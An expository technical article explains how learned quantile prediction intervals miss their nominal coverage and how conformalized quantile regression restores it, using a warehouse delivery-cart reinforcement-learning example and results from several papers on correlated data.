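# Conformal calibration of learned quantiles when the data are correlated, as in reinforcement learning

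## What do a learned quantile, its coverage and correlated data mean?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain an unknown number with a given probability. One common way to get this range is to train a model to output a low and a high quantile of the number, and to use the range between them. Training alone does not ensure that the range contains the number as often as it should. Conformal calibration corrects the range with data kept out of training, but its guarantee assumes that the order of the data carries no information. That assumption fails in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from the rewards that follow its actions, because each item of data depends on the one before.

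We use one invented example throughout. A learning program, the agent, steers a delivery cart in a warehouse and earns reward points for delivering parcels. At the start of each shift, it must give a range that has a 90% probability of containing the shift's total reward. Half of the shifts start with a full battery, and the total is equally likely to be any value between 40 and 60 points. The other half start with a weak battery, and the total can be anywhere between 10 and 30.

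### Conditional quantiles and the pinball loss

Let X be the input (here the battery) and Y the outcome (the total reward). The conditional quantile at level τ, written q_τ(x), is the value that Y falls below with probability τ when X = x. Formally, it is the smallest y for which the conditional distribution function F(y | x) = P(Y ≤ y | X = x) reaches τ. On weak-battery shifts 5% of the totals lie below 11 and 5% above 29, so the 5% and 95% quantiles are 11 and 29. On full-battery shifts they are 41 and 59. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) describes an interval from the quantile at level α/2 to the one at 1 − α/2, where α is the permitted miss rate. A miss rate of 10% gives the levels 0.05 and 0.95.

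A real agent does not know these distributions. It has a log of past shifts and must estimate the quantiles from it, which is the job of quantile regression, a method that Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, present it as an extension of least squares. Least squares estimates a conditional mean by minimising squared errors, while quantile regression minimises absolute errors with different weights on the two sides. This weighted error is the pinball loss. For an outcome y and a guess ŷ it equals

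- τ · (y − ŷ) if the guess is too low,
- (1 − τ) · (ŷ − y) if the guess is too high.

To see why the best guess is a quantile, suppose five shifts yielded 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 points, and take τ = 0.75. The loss is 0.75 for each point the guess falls short and 0.25 for each point it overshoots.

| Guess | Cost from rewards above the guess | Cost from rewards below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.0 | 0.5 | 24.5 |
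| 6 | 19.5 | 1.5 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The minimum is at 8, the smallest value with at least 75% of the rewards at or below it. Between 6 and 8, raising the guess by one point lowers the loss by 0.75 for each of two rewards and raises it by 0.25 for each of three, so the total falls. Between 8 and 30, it lowers the loss by 0.75 for one reward and raises it by 0.25 for each of four, so the total rises. The best guess depends on how many rewards lie on each side of it, so changing the 30 to 300 leaves it at 8, although the mean rises from 10 to 64.

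The same calculation works for any distribution. *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) derives the slope of the expected loss at a guess ŷ as (1 − τ)F(ŷ) − τ(1 − F(ŷ)), which simplifies to F(ŷ) − τ. Here F(ŷ) is the share of outcomes at or below ŷ, so the slope is zero where that share equals τ. More than one guess can minimise the expected loss. With τ = 0.8 in the example, every guess from 8 to 30 does. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (2011) proves that the minimisers are exactly the τ-quantiles.

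For the 5% quantile, the pinball loss is 0.95 for each point the guess is too high and 0.05 for each point it is too low, so the best guess is low. For the 95% quantile, the weights are swapped. A model with access to the input can make a different guess for each battery level. The conditional quantile function has the smallest expected pinball loss of any function of the input, a standard result that *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) applies to satellite data. This result is about the whole population, but a model is trained on a finite log, and Romano and colleagues point out that an interval between two estimated quantiles has no finite-sample guarantee.

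### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Marginal coverage is the probability that an interval contains the outcome, averaged over inputs and over the data used to build the interval. The target is 1 − α. Conditional coverage is the same probability at one fixed input, and requiring it to be 1 − α at every input is much stronger than requiring 1 − α on average. Three rules for the cart, all with 90% marginal coverage, show how much coverage at individual inputs can differ from the average.

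| Rule | Full battery | Weak battery | Coverage, full | Coverage, weak | Average coverage | Average width | Average pinball loss per endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional quantiles | 41 to 59 | 11 to 29 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 18 | 0.475 |
| Uneven | 40 to 60 | 12 to 28 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 18 | 0.500 |
| Constant | 12 to 58 | 12 to 58 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 46 | 1.200 |

The uneven rule never misses on a full battery and misses one shift in five on a weak one. Checking only the average coverage and average width would not distinguish it from the true quantiles. Their pinball losses differ, but only by about 5%, which noise in a small test set can easily hide.

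Its 90% coverage also depends on the mix of inputs, so it can change even when the intervals don't. The same rule would cover 95% of the shifts if three quarters of them began with a full battery, and 85% if three quarters began with a weak one. This matters for a learning agent because a change in how it drives the cart can change how often it starts a shift with a weak battery.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for the expected drop in blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients on average and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they make up at most 5% of the total.

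In general, no method can guarantee conditional coverage and still give intervals of useful length. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman, which shows that if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input, except inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. This is because a finite sample can never rule out that outcomes behave differently at an input nobody has seen. The problem disappears when the input is one of two battery levels, since each level recurs and one can check its coverage separately, but it remains when the input is a camera image, since hardly any image occurs twice.

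Calibration is the corresponding property of single quantiles. In the usual, average sense, a model is calibrated if, for every level τ, the outcome falls below its predicted τ-quantile with probability τ, averaged over inputs. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with individual calibration, which requires the model to output the true conditional quantile at every input. Individual calibration typically cannot be verified from finite data without further assumptions. All three rules meet the average condition at the two levels in the table. Under the uneven rule, for instance, 0% of full-battery totals and 10% of weak-battery totals lie below the lower endpoint, which averages to 5%.

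The constant rule ignores the battery. Its endpoints are the 5% and 95% quantiles of all shifts pooled, and in this example it covers 90% of shifts at each battery level. It is still almost useless, because on a weak-battery shift it allows for 58 points when more than 30 is impossible. It lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictions are and can be measured by the width of the intervals. Chung and colleagues use the same kind of predictor, pooled quantiles that do not depend on the input, to show that a calibrated model can be uninformative. A coverage guarantee is therefore useful only if the intervals are also narrow where the outcome is predictable.

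### Exchangeable data

Any statement about coverage on future shifts needs an assumption about how the past relates to the future. The usual assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every item comes from the same distribution and no item carries information about another. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. Data are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, so every order of the same items is equally likely.

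I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of a pair of zeros and ones in which (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/8, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 3/8. Swapping the two entries leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. But if the first entry is 0, the second is 1 with probability 3/4, instead of the 1/2 it would be if the entries were independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable but not independent, since every order is equally likely but each card changes the odds for the next.

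Now suppose that the warehouse is either quiet or busy each hour, that both states are equally common overall, and that each hour matches the previous one with probability 0.9. The sequence quiet, quiet, busy has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. The sequence quiet, busy, quiet has the same states in a different order, but its probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, one ninth of that. The hours are therefore neither independent nor exchangeable, even though each has the same distribution.

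Exchangeability is useful because it makes each number equally likely to hold any rank. Among twenty exchangeable numbers without ties, the last has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, whatever distribution they came from. Conformal calibration applies this to prediction errors, which gives the probability that the next error will exceed the earlier ones without requiring a model of the world. If the cart's battery ages and the errors gradually grow, the newest error will be the largest far more often than 1 time in 20.

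### Data from an agent that acts

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation the agent faces, such as the cart's position, its battery charge and the parcels waiting, and the action is what the agent does next. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that selects an action in each state. Each step produces a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. An episode is a run of transitions from a start to an end, here one shift. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a state onward, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 10 give a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. With γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted total, which the cart's agent has to predict. The replay buffer stores past transitions, and a learning agent draws random training batches from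 it. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play seven video games from the screen image, with a buffer of the latest million frames and batches of 32. Their network estimated expected returns, whereas distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the distribution of the return, for example through its quantiles.

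Successive transitions are correlated because each one begins in the state where the last one ended, and in a tenth of a second the cart barely moves and its battery barely drains. Neighbouring returns also share almost all of their rewards, because the return from one step equals that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step. If the agent predicted a new interval at every step, a breakdown late in the shift could cause a long run of intervals to miss their returns. A thousand steps from one shift are therefore much weaker evidence about coverage than single steps from a thousand separate shifts.

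Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, measured this kind of dependence in three standard test environments: balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a frozen lake and landing a spacecraft. They trained an agent in each and then froze its policy, so learning could not cause any of the dependence they measured. They then compared the distribution of later observations given a short known history with the overall distribution. The difference was far from negligible at short time gaps in all three environments. It shrank as the gap grew, though slowly in the pole-balancing task.

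Learning is a second reason the data are not i.i.d., because the distribution of the data changes as the policy changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this problem alongside correlation in time. Mnih and colleagues describe an agent that estimates moving left to be its best action. Its training samples then come mostly from the left-hand side, and if its estimate changes to favour moving right, they come mostly from the right. With this feedback loop, the agent can also get stuck in one region of the state space, which *Learning to Play* (2026) gives as one reason for training on randomly drawn past experience.

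The cart's agent must therefore produce a 90% interval for its next shift's return from a log of overlapping returns, collected under policies it no longer uses. What can we guarantee about how often such an interval will contain the return?

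## Why do learned quantiles miss their nominal coverage?

A learned quantile can miss its level even when the data are independent and the model has no inputs. Suppose the cart's log holds the totals of ten full-battery shifts, and the agent must predict a number that will exceed the next total with probability 90%. The 90% quantile of the log is the ninth smallest total. The ten totals divide the number line into eleven gaps, and the next total is equally likely to land in any of them. Nine of the gaps lie below the ninth smallest total, so the next total falls below it with probability 9/11, or about 82%. Duchi (2025) gives the general form of this rank argument in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*.

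Choosing the ninth total is partly a convention, because every value from the ninth to the tenth smallest total minimises the pinball loss on this log. The tenth would cover 10/11 of new totals, or about 91%. For an interval, the errors at the two ends add up. The range from the smallest to the ninth smallest total runs from the 10% to the 90% quantile of the log, but it spans only eight of the eleven gaps, so it covers 73% of new totals instead of 80%.

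This problem nearly disappears with more data. The same rule covers 89.1% with 100 observations and 89.9% with 1,000. These figures are averages over many possible logs, and coverage from any one log varies by chance. Duchi shows that this variation is roughly √(α(1 − α)/n) for n observations, or 3 percentage points at n = 100 and 1 point at n = 1,000.

When the quantile depends on inputs, its coverage can miss the nominal level for other reasons. The true quantile function may lie outside the model class, the model may overfit its training data, or a sharp model may have a lower pinball loss than a calibrated one.

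### What enough data would fix

*Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) summarises the classical theory of linear quantile regression. If the true quantile is a linear function of the inputs, and the number of samples n grows while the number of inputs d stays fixed, the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones and coverage converges to the nominal level τ, with deviations of order 1/√n. Later results also apply to finite samples, but they only bound the size of the coverage error and don't show whether coverage will be too high or too low.

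A model from the wrong class can still have correct marginal coverage. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) prove in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that if a model's marginal coverage is off by e, adding the constant that corrects it lowers the expected pinball loss by at least e²/(2ρ), where ρ is an upper limit on the probability density of the outcome at any input. So if a model can add a constant freely and minimises the expected loss, its marginal coverage is correct.

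The error then appears at individual inputs instead. For example, the cart's totals exceed the constant rule's upper endpoint of 58 on 10% of full-battery shifts but never on weak-battery shifts.

All of this applies only to expected loss, or to samples that far outnumber the inputs. Duchi's guarantee for quantile regression with d features allows a coverage shortfall proportional to √(α(1 − α) · d log n / n). With 100 features and 1,000 samples, this expression is about 0.25 for a 90% target, so the guarantee is of little use there.

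### A correct model with many inputs

Bai and colleagues found out what happens between these extremes, in a setting where the model class is right. The outcome is a linear function of d independent, normally distributed inputs, plus noise that does not depend on them. The true τ-quantile is therefore also linear. They let d and n grow together, keeping the ratio d/n at a small fixed value, and proved that for τ above 1/2 the coverage of the learned quantile approaches roughly

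τ − (τ − 1/2) · d/n.

With τ = 0.9 and ten samples per input, the formula gives 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86. It does not depend on the shape of the noise. In simulations with 100 inputs, the formula was accurate when d/n was small.

A prediction interval loses about twice as much coverage as a single quantile. At the same ratio, 90.5% of outcomes fall below the learned 95% quantile and, by symmetry, 9.5% fall below the learned 5% quantile, so a nominal 90% interval covers only 81%.

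The main reason is that errors in the coefficients make the predicted quantile too high at some inputs and too low at others, and the effects on coverage do not cancel. Suppose an error raises the cart's upper endpoint on a full battery from 59 to 61 on half of the shifts and lowers it to 57 on the other half. The endpoint is still right on average, but it covers 100% of the totals on the first half and 85% on the second, which averages 92.5% instead of 95%. With bell-shaped noise, even small errors reduce coverage, because outcomes become rarer towards the tail, so raising the endpoint adds fewer of them than lowering it by the same amount removes. Bai and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage is at least proportional to the squared coefficient error when that error is small. Their proof assumes that τ is above 3/4, that the inputs and the noise are symmetric, and that the noise has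 a single peak.

An error in the intercept, by contrast, moves the prediction in the same direction at every input, so it can lower or raise coverage. With normal noise the learned intercept is too low, which lowers coverage further, but Bai and colleagues show that it is too high for some other noise distributions. Their formulas let us separate the two effects. Let φ be the density of the noise at its true τ-quantile and φ′ the slope of the density there, which is negative in the upper tail of bell-shaped noise.

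| Source of error | Change in coverage, divided by d/n | Normal noise, τ = 0.9, d/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | τ(1 − τ)φ′ / (2φ²) | −3.3 points |
| Intercept | −τ(1 − τ)φ′ / (2φ²) − (τ − 1/2) | −0.7 points |
| Both | −(τ − 1/2) | −4.0 points |

The terms with φ′ cancel, so the total does not depend on the noise distribution. Even when the intercept error raises coverage, it never fully offsets the coefficient error in this setting.

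The approximation applies when d/n is small. When parameters far outnumber samples, the model can pass through every training outcome exactly. Its pinball loss is zero at every level τ, so τ no longer affects which solution training reaches. Bai and colleagues prove that gradient descent from zero converges to the interpolating solution with the smallest coefficients. If the noise is symmetric, a new outcome is about equally likely to be above or below this solution, so coverage is close to 50% whether the nominal level is 80% or 99%. Both ends of a 90% interval would converge to the same function, so the interval would have zero width.

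### Overfitting in neural networks

Bai and colleagues also trained models at τ = 0.9 on six real data sets and measured coverage on held-out data. The table gives the percentages for four of the data sets. For the last column, they trained only the final linear layer and left the hidden layers at their random starting values.

| Data | Training samples | Inputs | Linear model | Network, width 64 | Network, width 512 | Width 512, last layer only |
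|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| School achievement | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Medical spending | 12,524 | 139 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |
| Bike rentals | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |

The wide network did worst on every data set, but the same network came close to 90% coverage when most of its parameters stayed fixed. This suggests that the cause is the number of trained parameters. But the linear theory gives no formula for these networks, and they may also have overfit because training made 1,500 passes through the data.

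In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues tested whether the linear model's coverage fell short because the model class was wrong. They reduced the number of training samples in one of the medical data sets and replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones from a linear model, so that a linear quantile was correct by construction. Coverage was about the same with either set of outcomes. At one of the larger ratios of inputs to samples, it was 87.2% with the real outcomes and 87.0% with the artificial ones.

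Early stopping, the usual remedy for overfitting, may not be enough to reach nominal coverage. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, trained a network to give 90% intervals on synthetic data with a majority group and a more variable minority group. At the point in training with the lowest validation loss, the intervals covered only 80% of new outcomes in the majority group and 68% in the minority group. Coverage on the training data was much higher, so it did not reveal the shortfall.

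Newer networks can come closer to their nominal coverage. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) reports that, for every group of patients, its networks for predicting survival times had the lowest pinball loss of the methods compared. Their nominal 50% intervals still covered only 43% to 47% of outcomes, and their 80% intervals covered 72% to 78%.

### A loss that tolerates narrow intervals

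A model can have a low pinball loss and poor coverage because the loss changes slowly near its minimum. Moving each end of the cart's true quantile intervals inward by one point, to 42–58 on a full battery and 12–28 on a weak one, lowers coverage from 90% to 80%. This doubles the miss rate but raises the average loss per endpoint only from 0.475 to 0.500. The constant interval from 12 to 58 has the right coverage but a loss of 1.200, so choosing between the two rules by pinball loss would favor the narrowed intervals despite their poor coverage.

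Chung and colleagues prove that for any model with perfect average calibration on a finite data set, there is another model with lower pinball loss at every level and worse calibration on the same data. Their proof changes one prediction at a time. Suppose nine of ten shifts have totals at or below their predicted 90% quantiles, and the tenth has a total 20 points above its predicted quantile. That shift adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the loss. Raising its prediction to one point above its total reduces this to 0.1, but the model now covers all ten shifts instead of nine.

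This does not contradict the result of Jung and colleagues, which concerns expected loss over the whole population and shifts every prediction by the same constant. The proposition requires a model that can change its prediction at a single input, and shows only that there is a worse-calibrated model with lower loss, which training might never find. The model in the proof also covers too much of its training data, whereas the usual problem is covering too little of the new data. The two are connected because a prediction that follows one training outcome this closely is usually wrong for the next outcome at a similar input, and such errors reduce coverage in the same way as errors in the coefficients.

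In a synthetic experiment by Chung and colleagues, a network's test loss kept falling while its calibration got worse. When its validation loss was lowest, its intervals were narrower than the true spread of the outcomes, so they could not be correctly calibrated. Chung and colleagues found that regularisation did not solve this, and proposed training on a separate calibration loss instead.

### Correcting the fit without setting data aside

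Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, ran a linear simulation with 300 samples and between 1 and 90 inputs, again with a correct model and τ = 0.9. With one input, the miss rate was close to the intended 10%. With 15 or 30 inputs it was visibly too high, and with 90 it was more than twice the target. They developed three corrections that use all the data for training.

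Two of the corrections rely on leave-one-out coverage, the fraction of samples whose outcomes are covered when the model is refit without them. Measuring this directly takes n fits, one per sample, but Gibbs and colleagues show that a single fit to all the samples is enough. Solving a quantile regression gives each sample a weight, called its dual variable. The weight is τ if the outcome lies above the fitted quantile, −(1 − τ) if it lies below, and somewhere in between if the fit passes through it. Apart from ties, a sample left out of the fit would be missed if its weight is positive and covered if its weight is negative.

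A rough count with these weights reproduces the formula of Bai and colleagues. With 1,000 samples, 100 inputs and τ = 0.9, the fit passes through about 100 samples. For small d/n, their weights are spread roughly evenly between −0.1 and 0.9, so they average 0.4 and sum to 40. All the weights must sum to zero, so about 50 samples must lie above the fit and 850 below it (50 × 0.9 + 40 − 850 × 0.1 = 0). Only 5% of the training outcomes therefore exceed the fitted quantile, but about 90 of the 100 samples on the fit have positive weights, and each of these would be a miss if left out of the training data. Adding the 50 above the fit gives 140 misses in 1,000, or 86% coverage.

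The first correction trains the model at a level higher than the target τ, chosen so that the leave-one-out coverage equals τ. By the formula of Bai and colleagues, getting 90% coverage with d/n = 0.1 requires training at about 94.4%. In the simulations, this correction worked for d/n up to about 0.1. Above that, even a level of almost 1 gave too little coverage. At such a level, the fit lies on or above every training outcome but still passes through about d of them, and most of these would be misses if left out. The miss rate therefore can't fall much below d/n. With only five samples per input, d/n is 0.2, so the correction cannot achieve a 10% miss rate.

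The second correction is an additive shift. It fixes the intercept at a constant, again chosen to bring leave-one-out coverage to τ, and refits the other coefficients. This also failed at ratios of about 0.3 and above. The search nearly always returned the largest constant allowed, and larger constants did not help because the refitted coefficients offset the change. Gibbs and colleagues therefore combine both corrections with ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared coefficients that limits overfitting. Among the combinations that reach the right coverage, they select the one whose misses are least correlated with any single input.

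The third correction starts from full conformal prediction, which adds the new point to the training data with a guessed outcome and refits the model. The upper bound is the largest guess that the refitted quantile still covers. The new point influences the fit just as the training points do, which removes their advantage. For i.i.d. data this guarantees coverage of at least τ, but with many inputs it can cover far too much. An earlier randomised version has exact coverage, but its predictions are unstable. With 200 samples and 40 inputs, the average predicted quantile varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the random draw. Gibbs and colleagues make the method deterministic by replacing the random draw with a fixed threshold, the τ-quantile of the training weights. Each new prediction still requires much more computation than an ordinary regression.

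One comparison of the methods used data on crime rates and on how often people shared news articles, with 400 and 200 training samples. As the number of inputs grew, intervals from ordinary quantile regression missed the true value too often, while all three corrections reached the target coverage. The adjusted level and the additive shift gave the shortest intervals among the methods with accurate coverage. The fixed-threshold method gave wider intervals, but its misses were less correlated with the inputs.

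These corrections have weaker guarantees than their results might suggest. The proofs show that coverage approaches τ as n and d grow together, but they don't guarantee it for any particular sample size. They also assume i.i.d. data from a linear model with normal inputs and a ratio d/n below 2/π, or about 0.64. The corrections still worked on real data that did not meet these conditions exactly, but the models were linear regressions with at most 99 inputs, far simpler than a deep network. The independence assumption is harder to drop, because if we leave out one time step from the cart's log, the neighbouring steps, with their overlapping returns, remain in the training data. The model has then been trained on nearly the same outcome we are testing it on, so its leave-one-out coverage would look better than its coverage on a new shift.

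## How does conformal calibration add a coverage guarantee?

A more general way to correct learned quantiles is to hold out some data from training. The corrections of Gibbs and colleagues reuse the training data, and their proofs require a linear model. Corrections based on held-out errors don't have this requirement, because the model was not fit to the held-out data. Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, uses these errors to set the width of prediction intervals. In 2019, Romano and colleagues proposed conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which applies the same idea to learned quantiles. CQR works with any model that outputs a lower and an upper quantile, including a deep network.

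### Correcting an interval with held-out errors

Suppose the cart's agent now receives the list of waiting parcels as well as the battery level, which makes the totals more predictable. For a permitted miss rate α, CQR works as follows.

1. Split the log of past shifts at random into a training set and a calibration set of n shifts.
2. Fit a lower and an upper quantile on the training set, usually at the levels α/2 and 1 − α/2.
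3. For each calibration shift, compute the conformity score max(lower − y, y − upper), where y is the actual total and "lower" and "upper" are the fitted quantiles for that shift.
4. Sort the n scores and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score Q.
5. For a new shift, output the interval from lower − Q to upper + Q.

The score is the distance from the total to the nearest end of the interval, positive if the total is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. If the fitted interval runs from 12 to 20, a total of 23 scores 3, a total of 10 scores 2, and a total of 19 scores −1.

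Take α = 0.1 and 19 calibration shifts with these scores, already sorted:

−3.9, −3.6, −3.1, −2.8, −2.4, −2.2, −1.9, −1.5, −1.3, −1.0, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.5, 2.6

Thirteen scores are negative, so the fitted intervals contained only 13 of the 19 totals, or 68%. The rank k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 1.5. If the fitted quantiles for the next shift are 12 and 20, CQR outputs the interval from 10.5 to 21.5.

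The correction can also be negative. If the fitted intervals are too wide, the 18th smallest score might be −2, which means 18 of the 19 totals lay at least 2 points inside their intervals. CQR then narrows the interval from 12–20 to 14–18.

For 90% coverage, the method needs at least nine calibration shifts. With nine, k is 9, so Q is the largest score. With eight, k is 8.1 rounded up, which is again 9, but there is no ninth score, so by convention Q is infinite and the interval is the whole number line. In general, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration points, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

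The n + 1 in the formula corrects the small-sample error of ordinary quantiles. In the earlier log of ten totals, the ninth smallest fell short of 90% coverage. The conformal rank is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so CQR would use the tenth.

### Why the guarantee holds for any model

If the calibration shifts and the new shift are exchangeable, the interval contains the new total with probability at least 1 − α. Romano et al. and Angelopoulos et al. prove this with a four-step argument about ranks, in which only the last two steps need exchangeability.

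1. The new total y lies between lower − Q and upper + Q exactly when lower − y and y − upper are both at most Q. This is the same as saying that the new shift's score is at most Q. It is plain algebra and holds for any data.
2. The new score is at most the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores exactly when it is at most the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores, itself included. If it is larger than the k-th calibration score, adding it to the list leaves the first k places unchanged. If it is not larger, it takes one of those places. This is counting, and it too holds for any data.
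3. After training, the score is a fixed function of a data point. Applying one fixed function to exchangeable data points gives exchangeable scores. This is where the proof needs the calibration shifts and the new shift to be exchangeable.
4. Exchangeable scores are equally likely to appear in any order, so without ties the new score has the same chance of taking each of the n + 1 places. It lands among the first k with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability.

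In the example, k/(n + 1) is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

The proof doesn't assume that the fitted quantiles are accurate, so the guarantee would hold even for an untrained network with random parameters. The training data don't have to resemble the new shift either. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the calibration points and the new point only need to be exchangeable given the training set. The agent could fit its quantiles on correlated data, or on data from another warehouse, and still get valid intervals if the calibration shifts were exchangeable with the next one. But if the calibration shifts themselves depend on each other over time, steps 3 and 4 fail.

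However, the scoring rule must not depend on the calibration data. If we fit two models and keep the one with the smaller errors on the calibration set, its errors will tend to be smaller on the calibration shifts than on the new one. The scores are then no longer exchangeable, and the guarantee is lost. Tuning on the training set keeps the guarantee. Romano and colleagues, for example, use cross-validation on the training set to choose the levels of the fitted quantiles that give the shortest intervals.

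If no two scores are equal, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which is never more than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For a 90% target this gives 90.9% with 10 calibration points and 90.1% with 100. The correction therefore does not make intervals far wider than the given model needs to reach the target. Coverage can be higher when many scores are equal, as Romano and colleagues saw on two data sets of Facebook comment counts.

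### Controlling each end separately

CQR limits the total miss rate but not how the misses divide between the two ends. Every miss could be a total below the interval, which would be a problem for a warehouse manager who uses the lower end to promise deliveries. Romano and colleagues therefore give a second version with separate scores, lower − y for the lower end and y − upper for the upper end. Each end gets its own correction and its own permitted miss rate. The rank argument applies to each end separately, so if each is permitted 5%, the total miss rate is at most 10%.

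This makes the intervals wider. In the paper's experiments, the average width grew from 1.40 to 1.58 (13%) with neural networks and from 1.41 to 1.57 (11%) with random forests, which combine many decision trees, while coverage stayed nearly the same. This also takes more data, because a 5% miss rate at one end needs at least 19 calibration points.

### How wide are the intervals in practice?

Ordinary split conformal prediction has the same coverage guarantee, so the reason to use CQR is the width of its intervals. The ordinary method fits a single prediction, usually the mean, and uses absolute errors as scores, so every interval has the same width. This is fine when all outcomes are equally hard to predict, as with the cart's original totals. But suppose weak-battery totals ranged from 0 to 40 while full-battery totals stayed between 40 and 60. Even with perfect predictions of 20 and 50,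 the ordinary method would need a margin of 16 points on each side. Its intervals would be 32 points wide and would cover all full-battery totals but only 80% of weak-battery ones. The true conditional quantiles would give intervals 36 and 18 points wide, an average of 27, and would cover 90% of totals at each battery level.

Romano and colleagues compared the methods on eleven public data sets, including medical spending, bike rentals and crime rates. They split each data set at random 20 times, each time holding out 20% for testing. The conformal methods used half of the remaining 80% for training and half for calibration. The target coverage was 90%. Interval widths are relative to the average absolute outcome in each data set.

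| Method | Model | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | Random forest | 89.99% | 2.24 |
| Ordinary split conformal | Neural network | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Split conformal with scaled errors | Random forest | 89.95% | 1.82 |
| Split conformal with scaled errors | Neural network | 89.95% | 1.81 |
| CQR | Random forest | 90.33% | 1.41 |
| CQR | Neural network | 90.05% | 1.40 |
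| Uncorrected quantiles | Random forest | 92.62% | 2.23 |
| Uncorrected quantiles | Neural network | 88.51% | 1.49 |

All conformal methods had coverage within half a percentage point of 90%, as the theory predicts. With neural networks, CQR's intervals were 35% narrower than those of the ordinary conformal method and 23% narrower than those of the version with scaled errors, which divides each error by an estimate of the typical error at that input. That estimate comes from errors on the training set, which are too small when the model overfits. CQR had the narrowest intervals of the three conformal methods on ten of the eleven data sets.

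CQR gave narrower intervals than uncorrected quantiles, which is more surprising because the uncorrected quantiles could use all the data for training. One reason is that negative corrections narrow intervals that cover too much. For the forests, tuning may also explain part of the gain, because Romano and colleagues tuned the quantile levels for CQR but fixed them at 5% and 95% for the uncorrected forests. The drop in width from 2.23 to 1.41 therefore does not measure the effect of calibration alone.

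Uncorrected networks can cover far less than 88.5%, which is an average over data sets for one carefully regularised network. The wide networks of Bai and colleagues covered as little as 63% against the same target. Romano and colleagues also cite experiments by others in which a network's coverage varied from the intended 95% to well below 50%, depending on its training settings.

CQR sometimes gives wider intervals than the ordinary method. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) compared the two at a 95% target over ten random splits. On measurements of noise from aircraft wings, both methods covered about 95%, but the average interval width was 21.0 for CQR and 14.2 for the ordinary method. On crime rates, the widths were 0.68 and 0.65. The estimated variance of coverage across inputs on the wing data was about the same for both methods,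 so CQR's extra width did not make coverage more even. Fitting two extreme quantiles is harder than fitting a mean, and it helps only if the spread of the outcomes varies with the input and the model has learned how.

CQR has nonetheless become a common starting point for other methods. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025) covers eleven papers on predicting how much a treatment will help an individual patient, and describes CQR as one of two conformal methods of special importance in this field. It attributes CQR's popularity partly to quantile regression being well calibrated even before the correction. The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that this view is too optimistic for models with many inputs or parameters.

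### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The guaranteed 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new shifts. The warehouse would calibrate once and then use the same Q for months. If the 19 calibration shifts were unusually easy to predict, Q would be too small for all of those months. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the guarantee controls only the mean of the coverage.

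For i.i.d. data, we know the whole distribution of coverage across calibration sets. If we replace each score with the share of all possible shifts that have a lower score, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, provided there are no ties. The coverage obtained with a given calibration set is the share for Q, so it is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. It therefore has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which lets us calculate how much coverage varies for a 90% target.

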